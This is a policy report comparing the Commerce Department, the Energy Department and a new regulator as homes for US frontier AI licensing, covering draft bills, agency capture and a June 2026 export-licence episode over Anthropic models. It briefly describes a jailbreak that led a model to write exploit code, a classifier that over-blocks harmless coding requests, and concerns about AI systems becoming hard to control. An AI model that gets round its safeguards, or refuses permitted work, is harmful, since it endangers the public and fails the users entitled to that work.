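# Where to house federal AI licensing: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new regulator

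## What a licensing agency would have to do, and how to judge the candidates

In the United States, a company needs a licence or an equivalent approval before it can legally sell a new drug or put a new type of airliner into service. It needs neither to train or release an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law to change that. Members of both parties have drafted bills that would let federal officials test, approve or shut down frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Most of these bills identify such models by a compute threshold, a minimum amount of computation used in training, often 10^26 operations. The sponsors disagree about which department or commission should run the system.

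The White House has moved towards reviewing AI models without a statute. In May 2026, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* that the White House's options included a formal government review, while some officials wanted first access to new models but no power to block them. The June executive order took the milder course. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and under section 3(c) the order does not authorize any mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls the scheme voluntary in name only. If that is right, developers have the burden of a licence without its protections,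 because the administration reportedly finished the framework in August and declined to publish it.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, with a Republican president in office. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bills on frontier models but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). It is also unsettled which committee would handle them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

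### The steps of a licence

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a detailed design adapted from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for approving new types of aircraft. The developer needs the regulator's consent to continue at set points in the ordinary course of building a model.

A licensing agency would first have to decide which developers to cover. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer reports how much computation it plans to use, and only projects above 10^26 operations face further requirements. Officials can check that figure before the model exists, and spending on that scale is hard to hide. But computation becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. A model of late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. The agency would therefore need a way to move the threshold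 or cover models below it. Other proposals add financial thresholds, which the agency would need accountants to enforce. The rules that the AI developer Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, as the law firm Baker Botts reports in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

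Next, the developer submits an application. *Certified Safe* would require it to describe the model's architecture, training data, training timetable and planned release, and to forecast how capable the model will be at several checkpoints, the intermediate versions that engineers save during training. This would give the agency some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets. A board of officials and independent experts would then decide whether training may start.

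The comparison with aircraft is weakest in testing. During training, the regulator and the developer together list the requirements and plan an experiment for each; the developer then runs the experiments and the regulator verifies them. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or reliable ways to demonstrate each one, and warns that a firm may report false data. Agency staff would therefore have to devise tests and run some of them on the agency's own machines, since checking paperwork would not be enough.

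The agency must then decide whether to grant the license, usually by a deadline. The drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. The 2024 Senate bill that would put licensing in the Commerce Department allows 90 days and presumes approval, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office. If the deadline is short and approval is presumed, an understaffed agency ends up approving whatever it has no time to examine.

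An approval carries conditions, such as who may use the model and what safeguards must stay in place. Inspectors must then check whether the firm complies. The firm might secretly use a model internally, drop a safeguard after release, or release a different model from the one it submitted. If something goes wrong, the agency suspends the licence, much as the FAA grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024. Drug makers mostly recall bad products voluntarily, because they fear damage to their reputation and finances. *Certified Safe* argues that AI developers probably would not do the same, because their tolerance for risk differs from a regulator's.

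Last, a firm must be able to appeal when the agency rules against it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for federal agencies, ordinarily lets the firm sue in federal court, where a judge will want a written record of the agency's reasons. If those reasons rest on classified tests, the firm's lawyers may need security clearances to read them.

| Step | Staff | Computers and premises | Security clearances | Legal powers |
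|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Analysts, accountants | Little | Few | Compulsory reports; power to change the threshold |
| Application | Engineers who can read a model design | Secure storage | Some, to guard against foreign theft | Power to demand code, data and weights (the trained parameters) |
| Testing | Evaluation researchers; weapons and cyber specialists | Large computing clusters, cut off from the internet | Essential for weapons-related tests | Access before release; power to prescribe tests |
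| Decision | Senior officials, outside experts | Little | Anyone who sees classified results | Power to refuse, and a legal standard for refusing |
| Conditions | Engineers, lawyers | Little | As for the decision | Power to bind the developer after approval |
| Monitoring | Inspectors | Capacity to retest models | Inspectors at sensitive sites | Entry, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
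| Suspension | Staff on call at all hours | Capacity to retest at once | Staff who handle intelligence | Emergency orders, penalties |
| Appeal | Hearing officers, litigators | Secure hearing rooms | Adjudicators and the firm's lawyers | Rules for secret evidence |

### Four powers under one name

Not every bill calls for all eight steps, because sponsors use the language of licensing for four different powers.

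The agency would need the power to license a model or its developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguishes between licences to deploy a model and licences to develop one. Deployment licences resemble the permits common in other high-risk activities. Development licences add earlier control, which matters because someone may steal or leak a model before its release. A developer licence covers the company, and the agency reviews its conduct over years. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's charter framework of October 2026 takes this approach and adds federal approval of high-risk systems.

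A duty to undergo evaluation before release is weaker than a licensing requirement. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, the Senate bill that would assign this work to the Energy Department, would require developers to take part in testing and hand over what the department requests, but it sets no standard that a system must meet.

Congress could also have the agency license private auditors to examine the developers. The FRONTIER Act (2026), a House bill, would do this, calling the auditors independent verification organizations. The agency could then employ fewer evaluators of its own, though they would have to be good enough to recognize a bad auditor.

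The fourth power is the emergency halt. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains, that bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company. Anthropic's draft would only let Commerce ask a federal judge to stop a model. *Certified Safe* goes too far in treating any regulator that can force a recall as in effect an approval regulator, on the ground that it controls release in practice. Under a licence, the developer has to show that the model is safe and delay keeps it off the market, whereas under a halt power the government has to show danger and the model keeps running during any delay. An agency with only the halt power therefore needs timely intelligence and lawyers who can act quickly more than it needs a staff of examiners.

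### The candidates

The Commerce Department already has three relevant parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models with their developers' consent. Commerce also promotes American exports, so a licensing office there would share a department with staff whose job is to help the same firms sell. Whether Commerce has enough technical expertise is disputed. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a new laboratory to supply the science and engineering that Commerce needs, which implies that the department lacks enough now.

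The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, several of which do classified nuclear weapons work, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the weapons. It already has supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with security clearances. But it does not license civilian reactors, because Congress gave that task to a separate commission when it split the old Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. *Certified Safe* names both Energy and Commerce as possible homes. It puts its imaginary "Federal AI Administration" inside Energy only to make the example concrete, and says the design would work equally well in any kind of agency, new or old. That may be true of the procedure on paper, but the staff, powers and political pressure would depend on which agency was chosen.

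The remaining option is a new body, either an executive agency or an independent commission. The president can dismiss the head of an executive agency at will. The Ban Superintelligence Act would create an agency of this kind, a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which The News International describes in *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. An independent commission sits outside the departments, and its members have statutory protection from dismissal without cause. A new body starts with no staff and only the powers in its founding statute, but it also has no older mission to protect.

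### Four tests

Technical capacity is the ability to test AI models and judge the results. The strongest evidence of it is cases in which government testers found a danger that the developer had missed. Staff who have evaluated frontier models, computers powerful enough to run those models, and secure facilities are also evidence, while mission statements and budget requests count for little.

Existing authority means law already in force. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), the Institute for Law & AI separates three powers: tracking and licensing AI hardware, licensing the creation of models, and licensing their spread. It concludes that a comprehensive regime will probably need substantial new legislation. Useful evidence of existing authority is a statute, a regulation that an agency has enforced, or a court ruling, but not a testing agreement that a developer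 can leave.

Capture is harder to define. In *Insulating Agencies*, Rachel Barkow (2010) describes it as responsiveness to the wishes of the industry or groups under regulation, and identifies four causes. Industry has the money to watch an agency closely and challenge its decisions. It can also lobby and fund the legislators who oversee the agency. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, described constant threats of budget cuts if he regulated aggressively. Officials may hope for jobs in the industry later. Finally, the firms hold information that the regulator needs. This advantage is especially large in AI, where the developer has the model, the test results and many of the specialists.

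Lawyers traditionally recognize an independent agency by three marks: heads whom the president can remove only for cause, several members instead of one chief, and exemption from cost-benefit review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Barkow thinks these are poor protection against industry. Officials who belong to the president's party usually want to follow his agenda anyway, and those whom he asks to resign generally go. She puts more weight on five "equalizing factors":

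- where the agency's money comes from;
- who may be appointed, and what jobs they may take afterwards;
- its relations with other federal agencies;
- its relations with state officials;
- its political tools, such as publishing damaging information or giving public advocates a place in its structure.

Her argument has grown stronger since 2010. The Supreme Court has cut back agency heads' protection from removal, beginning in 2020 with the single director of the consumer finance bureau, and an executive order of February 2025 extended White House review to independent agencies. The funding test gives a mixed result for Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Authority, which would be funded by charter fees, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The fees would free it from annual budget threats but make its income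 depend on the companies it charters.

Barkow's account has two limits. First, she writes about cases where organized firms face a scattered public, and the public may not stay scattered on AI. In a November 2026 exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Second, Nicholas Bagley's reply, *Agency Hygiene* (2010), objects that her design advice leaves largely open what to do about an agency that industry has already captured. This objection matters more for Commerce and Energy than for a new regulator.

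Control by the president is a separate danger. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that are out of political favour, and that the risk of retaliation is greater because AI can produce expressive content. Independence from industry does not guarantee independence from the White House, or the reverse. Gillian Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, observes that the right design depends on what the agency should be independent from, and Congress has often had the president in mind. Barkow cites research by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran on agencies created between 1947 and 1990, which found that Congress chose the independent form more often under divided government, which returns in January 2027.

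Industry capture and presidential control have to be judged on different evidence. For industry capture, the evidence includes hiring between the agency and the industry, the agency's sources of funding and its record of refusing licences. A Tobin Project volume adds internal safeguards, such as official "devil's advocates" and a supply of independent experts. For presidential control, the evidence includes dismissals, decisions that change after a call from the White House, and favours to particular firms. Barkow warns that outsiders often cannot tell afterwards whether a decision reflected undue pressure or honest judgement, so an agency's structure has to count alongside its record.

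Stand-up time runs from the day a statute takes effect to the agency's first enforceable decision. The dates on which earlier agencies hired staff, finished rules and issued their first refusals are better evidence of it than deadlines in a bill. The 2025 Senate bill, for instance, gives Energy 90 days to establish a program, but a program can exist on paper long before it binds anyone. *Certified Safe* put the gap between generations of frontier models at one to two years in 2024. At that pace, an agency that took three years to start work would miss at least one whole generation. Until then the government would have only its existing powers, so a home agency that already holds some has an advantage from the first day.

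## The 2024 Senate bill that chose the Commerce Department

On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent Senate leaders a framework for overseeing frontier models. They wanted to stop AI from helping anyone build biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Developers would have needed a licence before releasing a model. The senators left open which part of government should issue it, listing four options with a sentence or two in favour of each.

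A new interagency body could copy the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments review foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. The senators thought it would draw on each department's specialists and keep the departments coordinated. The Commerce Department could use NIST and BIS. The Energy Department had expertise in high-performance computing, oversaw the national laboratories and had long experience with classified information, including the nuclear secrets that federal law calls "restricted data". The senators' argument for a new agency was that frontier models pose new risks that don't fit within any one existing agency's responsibilities.

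The senators made their most specific case for the Energy Department. For Commerce, they named two bureaus without explaining what either would do. Wherever the overseer was housed, they wanted it to have skilled AI scientists and engineers and to borrow specialists in biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and nuclear security from other agencies. If borrowing works well, the choice of home matters less for expertise than for who has the final say.

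The choice of agency also depends on which risks it is supposed to oversee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on catastrophic risks from AI, objected in *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that the senators had dealt only with misuse. MIRI argued that autonomous systems could become hard to control and cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people were using them. Energy's many weapons specialists are the right people to judge whether a model helps someone make nerve gas, but they have no special advantage in judging whether a model will follow instructions, so a broader remit would weaken the argument for Energy.

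### A veto in place of a licence

The four senators and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on 19 December 2024. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Developers would test their own models and send the results to Commerce, which could then prohibit a release. The word "license" does not appear in the bill. The bill is also milder than the framework in several other ways.

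| Subject | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer notifies the overseer before starting | No notice of training |
| Chips and cloud computing | Sellers vet customers and report large purchases | Sellers vet foreign customers; owners of very large data centers report their location |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
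| Release | Developer needs a licence | Developer reports test results; Commerce may prohibit release |
| Limits on use | Tiered licences, from vetted customers only to open source | None: Commerce prohibits release or leaves it alone |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations, with regular review | 10^26 operations; Commerce recommends changes to Congress |

The bill covers a model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and people in the United States can use it. The model must also be either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The condition about American users fits poorly with the bill's duties before release, because a developer could argue that a model still inside the company has no such users and is not covered until release. A court would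 probably reject this argument, since those duties would then never apply, but the sponsors could have avoided the dispute by adding a few words.

Commerce could not change the threshold itself. At least every two years, the Secretary would recommend changes to Congress, based on what AI models can do to increase weapons and cyber risks, and Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of the changes.

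The data center rule applies to sites with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A site of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Commerce would learn from the reports where in the country someone could train a covered model within weeks, but not whether anyone was doing so.

The president would appoint the head of the office, an under secretary of commerce for AI safety, with the Senate's consent. The bill would require the under secretary to have experience in national security but not necessarily in AI. The under secretary would hold the same rank as the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the bill does not protect the under secretary from dismissal.

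Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to open the office. Within a year of enactment, the under secretary would have to design the evaluation, write the rubrics for grading it, issue regulations, set rules for chip sellers and set standards for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. If the office opened on the last permitted day, it would have about six months to do this work. Its organization chart would be due to Congress 180 days after it opened, which in that case would be only days before the rules were due.

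### One model's path through the office

Suppose the rules are in force and a developer finishes training a general-purpose model on 1 March. The training used 3 × 10^26 operations, and the developer plans to sell access in the United States. During training, the developer already had to follow the office's red-teaming standards, which may address only the five listed risks. It also had to protect the model's weights from theft under standards from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and report to Commerce on both.

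In March the developer runs the office's evaluation, which must measure whether the model raises any of the five risks above a baseline. The bill defines that baseline as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. It leaves the method to the office. For biology, testers might compare how far people with some laboratory training get towards making a dangerous pathogen with and without the new model. The people without it could still use a search engine, a textbook or any AI model below the threshold. The baseline would rise as smaller models improved, so a new frontier model could pass the test partly because models outside the law had already become dangerous.

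On 1 April the developer sends the under secretary a written notice with its findings, and the under secretary accepts it on 10 April. The 90-day review period starts on acceptance. Because the bill sets no deadline for accepting a notice, an overworked office could give itself more time by accepting slowly. It could also decide not to review the model, since the under secretary "may" start a review but does not have to. The developer would then receive no letter of approval, because the bill requires the office to report a result only when it has conducted a review.

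Here the under secretary does start one, and has until 8 July to finish. Staff grade the developer's results against the rubrics and decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. The under secretary consults other agencies as appropriate and may ask the developer for more material. The bill doesn't expressly allow the office to run its own tests. The office might ask for access to the model as additional material, but the developer could dispute whether the bill allows that. Sen. Maggie Hassan's office calls the evaluation a "take-home test", which is a fair comparison because the office would see only the results the developer submitted, unless it found a way to check them.

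If the results show that the model gives substantial help with a pathogen and that its filter stops only some of the dangerous answers, the under secretary may prohibit the release. The under secretary must notify the developer within five days of completing the review and explain the decision. The developer can then improve the filter and ask for another review, which the office must treat as a priority and complete within 90 days of receiving the request. If the developer asks on 1 August, the answer is due by 29 October, almost eight months after training ended. Alternatively, the developer can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate".

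That phrase gives the Secretary no test to apply. On appeal, the Secretary could overturn a sound staff finding about pathogens because a foreign competitor was about to release a similar model, and the bill would not require an explanation. The department's job of promoting American business would affect licensing most directly in these appeals.

### Release during the review

The bill does not clearly prevent the developer from releasing the model in May, while the office is still reviewing it. It forbids the release of a model that the under secretary has prohibited, and in May there is no prohibition yet. The developer has already met its duties to run the evaluation, notify Commerce and submit the findings. The Secretary could close this gap by using a separate power to set timelines for those duties, for example by requiring notice at least 90 days before release. Without such a rule,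 the office could be reviewing a model that millions of people were already using, or one whose weights anyone could download. A prohibition might still cut off access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it could not recall weights already published.

The sponsors announced a presumption of approval, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated this, but the bill does not contain one. The effect would be similar in practice, because the government has to find a danger before it can stop a release. The developer may go ahead if the office does not start a review or finishes one without a prohibition. The bill has no provision for a review that runs past the 90 days.

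The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the presumption and the deadline in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), and argued that the bill would greatly improve security with little or no harm to innovation. It is plausible that the bill would do little harm to innovation, but the features that limit the harm also limit the security it would provide.

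After release, the office would have little to do. The bill does not require incident reports or let the office suspend a model that turns out to be more dangerous than the evaluation suggested. The office would therefore have to catch every problem in a single review, using test results it did not produce. The bill also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

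Anyone who knowingly released a model that the under secretary had already prohibited could go to prison for up to 10 years. Any other breach would bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the law. A developer that skipped the evaluation and released its model without notice would therefore risk fines and a lawsuit, but not prison. Ninety days of the maximum fine would come to $90 million, which a large company might accept as the price of reaching the market first.

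### Staff and money

The bill authorizes $50 million for the office without specifying a period. An authorization permits later spending but provides no money, so Congress would still have to appropriate the funds, leaving the office open to the budget threats that Levitt described.

The under secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the civil service rules in title 5 of the United States Code. The office could then make offers quickly and pay more than the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, which would help it compete with AI companies for the same people. The Center for AI Policy describes these 50 as the office's team of technical experts, but the office could also hire as many ordinary civil servants as its budget allowed. The bill also lets the under secretary remove the special appointees without regard to title 5, so the people best able to find a danger in a model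 would also be the easiest to fire for reporting it.

The staff must include people with expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The bill sets no special rules for staff who come from AI companies or leave to work for them, so only the general federal ethics laws would apply.

Eight agencies would each have to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year: the Energy Department, the NNSA, the Department of Homeland Security, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, BIS and NIST. The office would then have staff with security clearances and knowledge of weapons from the first day. But one NNSA physicist can't do the work of a testing team, and the bill doesn't require any agency to send more than one employee.

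### Why Commerce

When they announced the bill, the sponsors did not explain why they chose Commerce. They stressed competition with foreign adversaries, and Moran mentioned that they had taken feedback from across the technology industry. They most likely chose the department because it was already doing much of the work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers to report models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations to Commerce, and had told NIST to write guidance on evaluating cyber and biological harms. The sponsors could build on this without starting a new agency in the last weeks of a Congress.

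BIS would contribute most on hardware. The bill defines the chips it covers by their Export Control Classification Numbers, which BIS uses to decide which exports need a licence. Sellers of those chips and cloud computing providers would have to collect a foreign customer's name and internet address, the place where the customer will use the product, and the identity of its ultimate owners. The head of BIS could add to the information they must collect. They would also have to report customers who might threaten national security. BIS staff know these chips, their makers and how buyers hide their identities, though this knowledge doesn't show how well they have used the licensing power.

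NIST's director would help write the red-teaming standards. The director "may" also offer advice and technical help to the office and to developers through the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, but the bill doesn't require it. The Commerce unit with the most relevant experience would therefore have no fixed part in reviewing models, and the new office would have to build its own team of reviewers.

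For weapons risks, the sponsors relied on people outside Commerce. The bill's findings include warnings from senior officials at the Energy Department and at Argonne National Laboratory, one of Energy's laboratories. Energy would also help write the red-teaming standards and design the evaluation. In effect, the sponsors combined three of the options from April: an office in Commerce, scientific help from Energy and an interagency process that they compared to CFIUS. But in CFIUS the departments decide together and only the president can formally block a deal, whereas under the bill the under secretary would decide alone after consulting the other agencies.

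Dividing the work between Commerce and Energy is sensible if Commerce's officials can tell when to trust Energy's scientists, but the bill has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them. If the NNSA concluded that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon and Commerce's under secretary was not convinced, the model would go on sale.

### Thune and Klobuchar's certification plan

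An earlier, milder bill would have given Commerce a certification role. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312, in 2023. As introduced, it would have required an organization with a "critical-impact" system, the class with the heaviest duties, to assess the system's risks at least 30 days before making it public. The organization would then have had 90 days after finishing the assessment to send Commerce a report, so a company that finished on the last permitted day could have reported as late as 60 days after the release. The Secretary could have asked questions but could not have kept a system off the market based on the answers.

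Certification would come later. The Secretary would appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 people, including representatives of AI companies, and within a year of enactment would draw up a three-year plan for certifying critical-impact systems. The Secretary could issue standards for testing and verifying those systems only after sending the plan to the committee and to Congress. The standards would have to align with any relevant standards already written by private standards bodies. Once a standard covered a category of risk, companies would no longer have to answer the Secretary's requests for information about that category. A private body's standard could have the same effect if the Secretary thought it appropriate.

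The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for changes that would have brought the bill much closer to licensing. It wanted the bill to count advanced general-purpose AI as a critical-impact system, let the Secretary prohibit releases that posed an unacceptable risk, and scale fines with a company's revenue. S. 5616 included the first two in some form but kept a flat maximum fine.

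S. 3312 made more progress than its successor, S. 5616. The Senate Commerce Committee voted on 31 July 2024 to send an amended version to the full Senate, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) shows that Sen. Maria Cantwell formally reported it on 18 December. Romney introduced S. 5616 the next day. Neither bill became law.

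### After December 2024

S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, was introduced fifteen days before the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and it lapsed that day. The Senate had referred it to the Commerce Committee, and the American Institute of Physics lists its introduction as the only action. Romney retired from the Senate the day the bill lapsed. The Center for AI Policy had conceded that the bill came too late to pass and hoped that the next Congress would use it as a blueprint, but no senator appears to have reintroduced it. A 2025 Senate bill would instead assign the testing of frontier models to the Energy Department.

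Anyone who revived S. 5616 in 2027 would have to update the parts that name the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the institute's successor, CAISI, still had no authorization from Congress in June 2026. Getting enough votes would be harder. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majority in the Senate at 56 to 44, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, so the bill would need Republican support like that of Romney and Moran in 2024.

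## Commerce's export licences for AI models and chips

S. 5616 lapsed without a vote, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a 2018 export law to require a single company to obtain a licence for two frontier models. The requirement lasted 18 days. Commerce had never before used export law to control access to an AI model, so the episode is the closest thing to a trial run of the department as an AI licensing agency. Its longer record of licensing AI chip exports is better evidence of whether the industry influences its decisions.

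### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model before everyone else.

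The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work, and they only consult the Secretary of Commerce, along with several White House officials. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the May draft left the Secretary out of the consultations. The draft would also have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30, while some industry officials wanted 14.

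The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it significant that an intelligence agency makes the decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model meets them, and the public can't comment on them. The NSA is a sensible judge of whether a model can break into computer networks. But the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not by itself qualify a model as a covered frontier model.

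The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves any authority the law already gives a department. Commerce already had authority over exports, so the Commerce Secretary could still require a licence under a different law, and he did so ten days after the order.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received its approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

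Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had to apply for an "individually-validated license" and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

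In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not give the facts behind this concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards. The company later gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which said that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

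Anthropic's technical staff then met with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, and in a second letter he let Mythos 5 go to organizations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Fable 5, the version ordinary customers used, stayed under the licence requirement. On the same day OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this. The Center for American Progress cites a report of 8 July that the administration had then cleared a broad launch, and treats that clearance as the point when government approval of releases became normal practice.

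Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and both models came back the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had made three promises:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
- to report malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

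Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter blocks more requests for harmless coding help than before. The company offered designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing capacity for government research.

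Commerce appears never to have granted Anthropic a licence. It exempted some users, negotiated, and then dropped the requirement, which therefore worked as an emergency halt and a basis for bargaining. The public account describes nothing like an application judged against a standard. Anthropic's concessions resembled conditions a licensing agency might set for approval, but other developers could not learn from them how to avoid the same letter.

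### How export law reached a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute governing exports of items with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can require a licence to export an item to some or all countries by adding it to the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 entries, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It can also restrict particular customers, through a blacklist called the Entity List, or particular uses, such as making missiles. Applying any of these controls to AI models raises the questions of whether a model is an item that the regulations cover and whether letting someone use it is an export.

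Commerce had tried the first route with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule placed model weights on the control list and capped chip exports by country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it would have stifled American innovation. The law firm Mayer Brown says in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the rule is not being enforced. When officials became worried about Fable thirteen months after the announcement, they had no working control category for AI models.

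They used an "is informed" letter instead. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. BIS doesn't have to propose a rule or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it published a general rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Nvidia received some in 2025. These letters ordinarily concern specific buyers who might divert the product, but the Anthropic letter applied to every foreigner in the world.

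Lutnick cited two sources of authority, and neither fits easily. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a user in Canada. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had bypassed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

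Sending a model's weights to a server in France is clearly an export if the weights are a controlled technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer from India who works directly with the weights would probably fall under this rule, unless the engineer is a permanent resident. It is harder to say whether using a model amounts to exporting it, since a customer who types a question receives an answer but not the weights.

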